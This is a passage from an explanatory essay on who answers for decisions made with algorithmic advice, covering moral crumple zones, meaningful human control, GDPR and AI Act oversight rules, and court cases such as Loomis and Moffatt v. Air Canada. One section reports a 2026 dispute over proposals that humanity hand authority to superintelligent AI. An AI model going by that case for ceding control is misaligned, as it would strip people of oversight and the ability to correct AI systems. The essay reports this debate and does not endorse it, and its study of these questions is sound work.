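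If the manager, the firm's analysts and the supplier all contributed to a failed launch, the owners can ask each of them for a full account, but the firm has lost 10 only once, and somebody has to decide how to divide the loss. Kiener shows that victims still have somebody to ask when nobody is to blame. His argument doesn't establish that anyone is to blame for the crash, since on his account a person can owe an answer without having done anything wrong.

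Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that blame was hard to assign in companies and government departments long before machine learning, because many people each contributed a little to the result. They think that AI makes this worse, and that it matters because people who can escape blame have less incentive to be careful, victims are less likely to receive compensation, and the public may look for a scapegoat.

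Some philosophers are less worried about responsibility gaps. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* argues that some are welcome, and that autonomous machines have the advantage of letting people accept them. A possible example is a choice between two equally ill patients when only one bed is free, where any doctor who chose might feel guilty for years. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* adds that blame is not the only way to prevent an error from recurring. If software ignores every application from a woman, an engineer may be able to correct it without anyone being punished. This works only if somebody looks for the fault, and people who expect no consequences have less reason to look.

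### Blame without control

Sometimes people blame the wrong person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. While a car's crumple zone protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation by putting the blame on the nearest person, who had little control over what happened.

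Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979. Workers trying to clear a blocked pipe accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water. The automatic systems shut down the reactor, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The backup supply didn't arrive because somebody had left valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators had to infer the water level from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the reactor's core melted.

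A newspaper headline two weeks later blamed the accident mainly on human error. The presidential commission that investigated it found problems throughout the system, but wrote that the equipment would have kept the accident minor if people had not failed. Elish accepts that the operators made it worse, but points out that other people had designed a control room that hid what was happening, and that managers had known about the blocked pipe for weeks and kept the reactor running.

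Elish sees the same danger in automated vehicles. In 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed a woman crossing the road with her bicycle in Arizona. The person at the wheel, whose job was to monitor the car and take over in an emergency, faced possible criminal charges. Elish chose these cases because they illustrate her idea, so they can't show how often the public blames the wrong person.

If the software displayed only the word "launch", the firm allowed five minutes for each decision, and the board treated the manager's signature as proof of a careful review, the manager would have formal authority but lack the time and information to use it.

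Expecting blame can also change the decision. Suppose a successful launch is worth 1 to the manager's career and the safe option is worth 0. A failed launch is worth −1 if the software recommended it and −3 if the software advised against it. The manager will launch on the software's advice whenever the chance of success is above 0.5, and against its advice only when the chance is above 0.75. The firm's own threshold for launching is 0.625 in both cases.

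If the software recommends a launch but the manager knows something that lowers the chance of success to 0.55, the manager will launch anyway, and the firm can expect 8.8 instead of 10. If the software advises against a launch but the manager has good reason to think the chance is 0.7, the manager will choose the safe option, and the firm will get 10 instead of an expected 11.2. In both cases the firm loses 1.2 on average, even though the manager judged the product correctly. The manager would apply the firm's threshold only if the penalty for a failure were five thirds of the reward for a success, whatever the software recommended.

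### Explaining a decision that software made

Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić (2025), in *‘Let Me Explain’*, studied experts who could not easily overrule software but still had to explain its decisions to clients. One setting was a German bank with about 135,000 employees. In 2017 its management gave loan decisions to a machine-learning tool. Consultants had previously made these decisions themselves and could adjust the terms to suit a customer. Now they entered the customer's details and clicked a button. If the tool refused the loan, it produced a page of brief reasons.

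The tool's reasons often made no sense to the consultants. One described a customer with an above-average income and no debts whom the tool refused because of an "unstable financial situation". Many consultants kept the page out of sight and gave reasons of their own, such as a new income threshold caused by inflation. In one meeting, a consultant blamed a customer's credit history. When the customer said they had no outstanding debts, the consultant insisted there must be a negative entry.

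The customers still treated the consultants as the experts. One said, "I guess you know best." Customers therefore credited the consultants with decisions the consultants had not made and sometimes did not understand. The consultants had reason to encourage this belief, because they feared customers would otherwise see no need for them. They also heard few complaints, since most customers applied for a loan only once every few years and could try another bank.

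The other two settings turned out differently. At a plant-breeding company, seed sorters also hid the software's role at first, answering questions with vague remarks about the colour of the seeds. But they worked constantly with the same supply chain managers, who asked for better explanations, and they gradually started to use the software's own outputs. At a consumer goods company, recruiters showed the software's graphs and scores from the beginning, because the senior managers they served doubted that recruiters had any special expertise. Mayer and colleagues conclude that clients accepted the decisions more readily when experts could learn what the clients needed and adapt their explanations.

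Acceptance isn't evidence that an explanation is true, and an expert who knows a client well might invent a more convincing reason. The study also compares only three organisations, which differed in many ways. It does show in detail how the duty to explain can fall to someone who neither made the decision nor knows the reasons for it. At the bank, the people who chose the software could have explained that choice, but they never met the customers.

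The study relied on interviews and observation, so it describes how these experts felt about losing a decision. It doesn't measure how far advice reduces people's sense of responsibility in general, or how much less others blame them. Measuring those effects would take experiments in which some people make a decision with advice and others make the same decision without it.

### Meaningful human control

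The bank's customers dealt with a person at every step, but that person controlled nothing. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue that having a person "in the loop" is not enough for control. They were responding to the debate over weapons that choose their own targets. Many governments and campaigners wanted people to keep "meaningful human control" over these weapons but had not said exactly what the phrase meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two conditions, and a system must meet both.

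The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts. One example is an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies. Most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow, and it had learned to detect snow. Its answers were mostly right, but it was not tracking the difference its users cared about.

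In the launch example, suppose the board realises that a failed launch would damage the brand, which raises the threshold from 0.625 to 0.75. If the software still recommends a launch at a forecast of 0.7 because its builders hard-coded the old payoffs, it no longer tracks the firm's reasons, even if its forecasts are perfectly calibrated. Software that predicts first-month sales when the firm cares about lasting demand also fails to track the firm's reasons.

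The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand its capabilities and possible effects, or be in a position to. That person must also be able to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Similarly, drunk drivers may be unable to control the car when they crash, but people hold them responsible because they chose to drink. The firm might meet the condition through an analyst who knows that the software was trained only on launches in stable markets. If the analyst leaves and nobody else understands the software, the firm no longer meets the condition, even though the screen looks the same.

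Neither condition requires a person to approve each decision. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that users have a duty to check in advance whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers must make this check possible. A manager who sees only the word "launch" can't check whether the forecast is near the threshold. Some of the responsibility for a bad launch therefore belongs to whoever decided to hide the probability.

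A system can meet both conditions and still pursue a bad goal, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge. The conditions also don't settle whose reasons count when people disagree. Owners may want the software to favour the most profitable launch, while employees want it to favour the one that keeps a factory open, and the software can't track both groups' reasons when they conflict.

### Original and derived judgement

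In business, one traditional answer, argued by Knight, is that the owners' reasons come first because the owners bear the uncertainty. Hankamer School of Business' *AI and Human Judgment* (2026) presents a version of this idea from Peter Klein, who teaches entrepreneurship at Baylor University (not Gary Klein, who studied firefighters). Klein distinguishes original judgement, which means setting goals and priorities and accepting responsibility for the outcome, from derived judgement, which means making decisions within goals and limits that someone else has set, as an employee does.

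Klein thinks AI is very good at derived judgement, such as recommending prices or comparing plans against criteria that people have chosen, but he argues that it can't choose the ends. He concludes that final decisions should rest with "individuals who bear responsibility for outcomes", and that nobody can delegate authority and accountability to software.

The distinction shows who pays for a failed launch. The owners chose the business and its goals, and they lose the 10 whether the manager or the software made the decision. But the distinction can't settle which of the two should decide, because both would be exercising derived judgement on the owners' behalf. Taken literally, Klein's conclusion would exclude the manager too, because the manager receives a salary whether or not the launch succeeds.

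One reply is that managers have a reason to be careful that software doesn't, because they can lose their bonuses or their jobs. Whether a bonus makes them careful depends on its terms. Suppose the manager receives 5% of anything the firm earns above 10 and pays nothing if it earns less. A successful launch brings the manager 0.3 and a failure costs the manager nothing, so the manager gains from launching even at a 0.2 chance of success, when the launch is worth only 3.2 to the firm. Software that applied the owners' threshold would not launch at that chance.

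Klein's argument is more persuasive about goals. Software can suggest them, as a language model in effect did when it recommended putting the AI companion's users ahead of the investor's demands, but the owners still have to adopt them and live with the results. He also thinks people should keep making some derived decisions for practice, because a firm that automates all its routine decisions may eventually have only a few senior people able to make the important ones.

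### The price of insisting on a human decision

If the machine is more accurate, requiring a person to decide makes outcomes worse. In the insurance example, the handler alone gets 80% of claims right and the deferral rule gets 85%, so requiring the handler to decide every claim would produce 500 more mistakes per 10,000 claims. Often the person who wants a human decision is not the one harmed by the extra mistakes. When the judges in the bail study overruled the algorithm, arrests and missed court dates rose by 15%, and the victims of any extra crimes had no say in who made the decision.

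A firm can keep people answerable without having them decide each case. It can name a director who answers for choosing the software, setting its payoffs, deciding which cases it handles and checking its results. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a similar proposal for weapons, under which commanders remain responsible if they follow proper procedures before using a system that selects its own targets. They agree that control doesn't require a person to act at the moment of attack, but doubt existing procedures are good enough for future weapons.

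Checking results works best for decisions that a firm makes often. An insurer can review thousands of claims a year, but a firm with two launches a year has too few results to show whether its software has become less accurate. For rare decisions, making someone answerable for the audit doesn't achieve much, and the director has to justify the choice of software by the data it learned from and what it leaves out.

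A stronger objection is that people affected by a decision may want to argue with someone who can change it. A borrower whose application the software has wrongly refused gains nothing from learning that the tool is accurate on average. The German bank's customers did speak to a person, but one with no power to change the result. A bank could meet this need by letting customers appeal to someone who can see the reasons and reverse the decision, while leaving ordinary applications to the software. (For some decisions, the law gives the person affected a right of this kind.)

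The firm can also compensate people without finding anyone to blame. Matthias notes that society already shares the costs of some faultless accidents through insurance and taxes. A bank could pay for the software's mistakes out of the money it saves. But if paying were cheaper than correcting a mistake, compensation alone would give the bank little reason to investigate it.

### The November 2026 dispute

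In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued publicly about a much larger version of this question. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, believed humanity would hand authority to superintelligent systems and in many cases should. Proponents argue that once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than anyone, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare handing over control to giving up driving once self-driving cars are safer.

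Executives at rival companies objected. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that he wanted people to surrender their free will. In his reply, printed in full in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he separated governing society from carrying out particular tasks. He wrote that people should not give up self-determination for efficiency even if autocracy led to better decisions, which he doubted, and that the same applied to government by AI. He said his views were mixed on tasks such as driving a car or designing a drug, where automation could save many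 lives, but he wanted limits on, for example, letting AI build its successors without meaningful human supervision.

Mills had cited earlier remarks by Amodei that people would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, but would also want to stay in charge of many decisions even if they made those decisions less well. Axios, which published the report, stood by it. Amodei accused some rivals of repeating slogans about human control while selling similar products. These executives' companies all profit when customers hand tasks to AI, so the executives' statements are weak evidence of what the companies will do. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reported that, according to Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code in September.

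Amodei's distinction is also useful within a firm. The owners have the right to choose the firm's goals however well they forecast demand, so more accurate software is no reason to take that right away. But a manager's claim to decide on individual launches rests partly on deciding well, so better software weakens that claim.

The line between automating a task and governing is less clear when many organisations automate the same decision. If every bank in a country used the same software to decide on loans, each would have automated one task, but together they would determine who could borrow. Each bank's director could answer for that bank's use of the software, but nobody would be answerable for the combined result.

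## What the law requires of the person who decides

If every bank in a country relied on the same credit score, it would be hard to say who had refused a borrower a loan. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a version of this problem in 2023, and its answer depends on how much the score influences the lender.

### A credit score that counts as a decision

*OQ v Land Hessen*, decided by the CJEU in 2023, began when a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it unfavourable information about her. SCHUFA's scores are probabilities that a person will, for example, repay a loan, based on how people with similar characteristics have behaved. OQ asked to see her data and to have some of it erased. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that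 the lenders made the actual decisions.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

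The CJEU ruled that SCHUFA makes a decision when it calculates a credit score, if the lender "draws strongly" on that score. SCHUFA had argued that it only produced a number. The court held that a "decision" can include a probability, and it relied on the German court's finding that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. If calculating the score did not count as a decision, people would have nobody to ask for an explanation, because SCHUFA could say that it had not made the decision and the bank would not know how the score was calculated.

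The lenders had formal authority, since any of them could have lent to OQ despite the score, but the court attached the legal duties to the real authority, which lay with the score. Verfassungsblog (2023) stresses that this conclusion rests on a factual finding about how banks behave. The court did not say how often a lender must follow a score before the rule applies.

A high refusal rate among applicants with low scores does not by itself show that the score determined the outcome. If a bank refuses 95% of them, its staff might have refused nearly all of them anyway because of their debts. A better test would compare applicants with similar finances whose scores fall just below and just above the bank's usual limit. If the bank refuses 95% of the first group and 20% of the second, the score accounts for most of the refusals in the first group. If it refuses 95% and 90%, the score has little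 effect. An accurate score is more likely to count as a decision under this test, because lenders have good reason to follow it more closely.

In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The CJEU held that the customer was entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles the credit agency had actually applied. A complex formula would not be enough, but explaining how different personal data would have changed the result could help. If the agency claims a trade secret, a regulator or court must weigh that claim against the customer's right to an explanation.

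### When a human reviewer counts

Organisations can avoid Article 22 by having a person make the decision, but only if that person plays a real part in it. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* describes a 2023 ruling by the Amsterdam Court of Appeal about four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for suspected fraud. Uber said that software had flagged the drivers and two members of its risk team had then made the decision, under internal rules that required them to consider other facts.

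The court found that Uber had not explained how its staff influenced the decisions about three of the drivers, and saw no evidence that the company had given those drivers a chance to respond. It treated those decisions as solely automated. Uber had interviewed the fourth driver before closing the account, so the court accepted that a person had probably been involved. According to *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, Uber had also not shown that the reviewers had enough information and authority to change the result.

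A manager's decision to launch a product is outside Article 22 because it isn't about a particular person. When the insurer lets software decide routine claims and the software refuses one large enough to matter to the customer, the insurer needs one of the three legal grounds and has to offer a human review. Claims that go to the handler are outside the rule if the handler really decides them. If the handler sees the software's recommendation and nearly always follows it, the reasoning in both cases suggests that the software is still deciding.

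The insurer would probably argue that automation is necessary for its contract with the customer. At present, an equally effective human alternative can count against that argument. The European Commission has proposed changing this in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objects that the proposal would move Article 22 away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) explains an April 2026 compromise text that would keep the prohibition but clarify that a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it.

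Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the proposed changes to earlier cases, including Uber's, in a study for the European Trade Union Institute. They concluded that Uber could have argued more easily that it needed automated fraud detection, and that the drivers could have found it harder to obtain the evidence. The amendments are not yet law. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reported in October 2026 that the member states had agreed a negotiating position, but the European Parliament still had to agree its own.

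### What Article 14 asks of an overseer

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, including many used for hiring, lending and policing. Article 14 of the Act deals with the person who oversees such a system, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR protects the person affected by a decision. The current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a form that lets overseers do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The examples show what this might mean for a loan officer who uses software that predicts default.

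| The overseer must be able to | Example for a loan officer |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Know that it learned from salaried borrowers and may be wrong about self-employed ones |
| Stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much | Notice having agreed with its last 200 recommendations |
| Interpret its output correctly | Know whether a 10% chance of default covers one year or the whole loan |
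| Disregard, override or reverse its output | Lend to someone with a poor score |
| Intervene or stop it safely | Suspend it when it starts refusing everyone in one town |

An additional rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, bars anyone from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The second check helps less than it seems to, because software that searches for similar faces will tend to make mistakes that look convincing, and the same resemblance may fool both people.

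Article 14 names the tendency to over-rely on a system "automation bias" and requires the system to help overseers remain aware of it. But awareness may not be enough, since notes about the AI's error rate didn't help people with the difficult hotel reviews. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, also point to an uneven division of responsibility between the provider of a system and the organisation that uses it. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the bank decides whether a loan officer has five minutes or fifty for each application. (Another article of the Act requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.)

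Article 14 requires effective oversight but doesn't define how many errors an overseer should catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) examines how to check whether an organisation meets the requirement. Suppose software makes 1,000 yes-or-no loan recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and a loan officer overrides 60, including 20 of the wrong ones. The officer has corrected 20 errors and added 40, so the total rises from 50 to 70. The officer may have understood the system and used every power in Article 14, yet the applicants as a group would have been better off without the review. The bank could discover this only by checking how the overrides turned out.

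None of these duties applies yet. The amendment that postponed them took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, lawmakers had separated it from the rest of the Digital Omnibus to meet that deadline. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI that is part of regulated products. Article 22 of the GDPR already applies, so a bank that relies on a credit score must already offer a meaningful review.

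### A judge with a risk score

American courts have no general equivalent of Article 22, but judges must give defendants due process, meaning a fair legal procedure. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered whether a judge could use a risk score in sentencing. Prosecutors believed that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to the lesser charges of trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without the owner's consent.

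The report prepared for sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to rate the risk of reoffending from one to ten. All three of Loomis's scores were high. The report included a warning that such scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether to imprison someone. The judge nevertheless mentioned the scores, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, when ruling out probation. The two sentences totaled 11 years, six of them in confinement.

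Loomis argued that he couldn't check a score whose method was secret, that he had a right to an individual sentence, and that COMPAS improperly took gender into account. COMPAS predicts how a group of similar people will behave, not what one person will do. The same is true of any probability based on past cases, including a forecast for a product launch, so it can't be a reason to reject all such probabilities. Loomis's expert witness made a stronger point, that the judge didn't know whether the comparison group came from Wisconsin, New York or California.

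The court upheld the sentence and allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores within limits. According to Today's General Counsel's *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing*, judges must be warned that the method is secret, that nobody has validated the tool in Wisconsin, and that some studies raise questions about whether it rates black offenders as high risk disproportionately often. Judges also can't use a score to justify a longer or shorter sentence. The warnings are a reason for caution, but they don't specify how far to discount a score, so a judge still doesn't know whether a rating of eight should count almost fully or hardly at all.

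The court upheld Loomis's sentence because other factors supported it and the COMPAS score had not determined it. The sentencing judge said he had used the score to corroborate his findings and would have given the same sentence without it. If so, the score did not help him choose the sentence. His statement cannot be verified, because he had seen the score before deciding. A provisional sentence recorded before he saw the score would have been better evidence.

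Treating the score as corroboration is also dangerous. COMPAS draws on the criminal file, and the judge relied on Loomis's history as well, so he may have counted the same facts twice, as the radiologists did with their X-rays.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court and the CJEU both asked whether a score had determined the result. The CJEU relied on what banks usually did with low scores, while the Wisconsin court relied on one judge's explanation of one criminal sentence. A pattern of decisions is harder to explain away than a single decision. In a separate opinion in the Wisconsin case, *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that judges who consider such tools must put "a meaningful process of reasoning" on the record. This would help an appeal court see how a judge had used a score, though a judge can also write good reasons for a decision that the score determined.

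### A company and its chatbot

A customer who takes a company's advice has much less to prove. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned Jake Moffatt, who needed to fly to Toronto after a grandmother's death. Air Canada's website chatbot said customers could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights and applied, but the airline refused because its policy didn't allow claims after travel. A web page the chatbot had linked to gave the correct rule.

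Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. The tribunal also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another. It awarded $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

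The decision in Moffatt v. Air Canada puts the duty to check advice on the company that supplies it, rather than on the customer. A judge reading a COMPAS score, by contrast, is supposed to know its limits. The difference makes sense because the airline could have tested its chatbot against its own policy, while Moffatt could not.

The Air Canada case is a weak guide to harder ones. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, and the airline gave it little evidence, not even a copy of the contract terms it relied on. The chatbot had also made a definite statement about a rule the airline itself had written. If it had instead forecast a 70% chance that fares would fall the next week, and they rose, the forecast might still have been well calibrated. A customer would have to show that the airline had been careless in producing the forecast, not just that fares had risen.

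### Doctors who follow or reject advice

In a professional negligence claim, an injured patient generally has to show that the doctor gave worse care than a reasonably competent doctor would have given, and that this caused the injury. Courts compare what the doctor did with accepted practice, so a doctor who follows bad advice from software can't simply blame the software, and rejecting good advice isn't automatically negligent.

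Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, examined when doctors who use AI may be liable under American law. A doctor who gives standard care is usually safe from liability, even if the software correctly recommended something else that would have been better for the patient. A doctor who departs from standard care because of the software's advice may be liable if the patient is harmed. Price and his colleagues concluded that the legally safest way for doctors to use AI is to confirm decisions they would have made anyway.

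This could do patients a lot of harm. Suppose the standard dose of a drug works for 70% of patients of a certain type, and software correctly identifies a higher dose that works for 75%. Following the software would help five more patients in every hundred. But the 25 for whom the higher dose fails could argue that their doctor departed from accepted practice, while the 30 for whom the standard dose fails could not. The problem should shrink if using the software becomes accepted practice, and doctors who ignore it may then have to justify doing so.

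Experimental evidence suggests that ordinary people already give some weight to a machine's recommendation when they judge a doctor's liability. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four descriptions of a doctor choosing a drug dose. The AI recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. When the AI recommended the standard dose, doctors who accepted the advice faced a lower risk of liability than those who rejected it. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, doctors who rejected it and gave standard care got no similar protection. The researchers concluded that negligence law is unlikely to discourage doctors from using such tools.

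Bernstein and colleagues asked American adults to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or lung cancer (*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, 2025). Participants were more likely to side with the patient if an AI had flagged the problem than if the AI had missed it too. Telling participants how often the AI made mistakes tended to help the radiologist.

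The error rate matters because jurors see only the cases that went wrong. Suppose 1% of scans show a bleed, and software flags 90% of those and 5% of healthy scans. A flagged scan then has only about a 15% chance of showing a bleed, so a radiologist who examines one and finds nothing will usually be right. But a juror who hears only that the software flagged the scan and the patient died may think the radiologist was careless. Both experiments used short written cases, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the evidence, so the effects in court could be smaller or larger.

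If radiologists expect this reaction, they may order more tests for every scan the software flags, regardless of their own reading. The software's flags then determine which patients get more tests, even though the hospital's rules leave that decision to the radiologist.

### Green's objection to oversight policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some require that staff be free to overrule an algorithm, and others require human involvement to be meaningful. Green argues that people can't reliably do what these policies expect of them, because they follow bad advice, reject good advice and struggle to judge an algorithm's quality.

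His second objection is that such policies can do harm by making people comfortable with algorithms that governments should not be using. An agency can answer criticism of an inaccurate tool by saying that a staff member makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, the staff member gets the blame (Elish calls this a moral crumple zone), and the officials who chose the tool avoid hard questions about it.

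Green proposes that the burden should fall on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and show evidence that any planned human oversight will work. The public could then review the justification, and the agency would need approval through a democratic process.

In the bail study, most judges did worse than the algorithm, which supports much of his argument. But some did better, so we can't conclude that nobody can oversee an algorithm. His proposal deals with this well, because a test could show which staff are good at oversight and what information they use.

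An agency could test whether staff catch the algorithm's errors by giving them old cases with known outcomes, along with the algorithm's recommendations. If 100 of the recommendations were wrong, the agency could estimate the share of errors that staff catch to within about 10 percentage points. It would also need to count how many correct recommendations they reject. The test would probably overstate how well staff catch errors in ordinary work, because people look harder for mistakes when they know they are being tested, and errors are rarer in ordinary work. Repeating the test after the system is in use would show whether staff had stopped looking for mistakes.

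For rare decisions, such as whether to build a flood barrier, an agency could still examine whether an algorithm is suitable at all, which is the first part of Green's proposal. But if an algorithm would make fewer mistakes than the present staff, people will be subject to worse decisions for as long as the review delays its use.

### Reasons for keeping a human decision-maker

Even if people rarely improve an algorithm's decisions on average, someone whose claim has been refused may have information that the software lacks. Suppose an insurer's software refuses 200 routine claims and is wrong about 25 of them. A handler who is right 80% of the time and reviews all 200 would make 40 mistakes, which is worse than the software alone. If only 50 customers appeal, including all 25 with good claims, the same handler would correct 20 of the wrong refusals and wrongly pay five of the other claims,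 leaving ten mistakes.

Appeals work here because customers who know the refusal is wrong are more likely to complain, so errors are common among the cases the handler sees. In this example, review helps if more than a fifth of the appeals are justified. Customers can also bring new evidence, such as a receipt, which would raise the handler's accuracy. The calculation assumes that everyone with a good claim appeals, but people who are ill, busy or unsure of their rights often don't. The insurer could therefore also check a random sample of refusals that customers didn't appeal.

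A second argument for human decisions is that people can give reasons. Wisconsin's appeal courts overturn a sentence if the judge imposed it "without the underpinnings of an explained judicial reasoning process". A defendant can attack a judge's reason by showing that it is false or irrelevant. A defendant can't attack a risk score of eight out of ten in this way without seeing how the tool calculated it, and Loomis could not see that. But software can sometimes produce explanations of its results, and people sometimes invent theirs, as the German bank's consultants did when the software refused a loan. So this argument favours decisions with reasons that someone can check, and people don't always provide such reasons.

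Many people think a criminal sentence is legitimate only if a public official who answers to the public imposes it, because sentencing is a use of public power. If a better risk score were enough to justify handing over that power, the company with the best data could in effect decide who goes to prison. Wisconsin's voters, for example, elect their judges and can remove them, but have no vote on how a private company weighs a defendant's record. Under this argument a judge may still use a score, but someone other than its manufacturer has to be able to examine it. The argument is much weaker for an insurance claim or a product launch, where nobody exercises power on the public's behalf.
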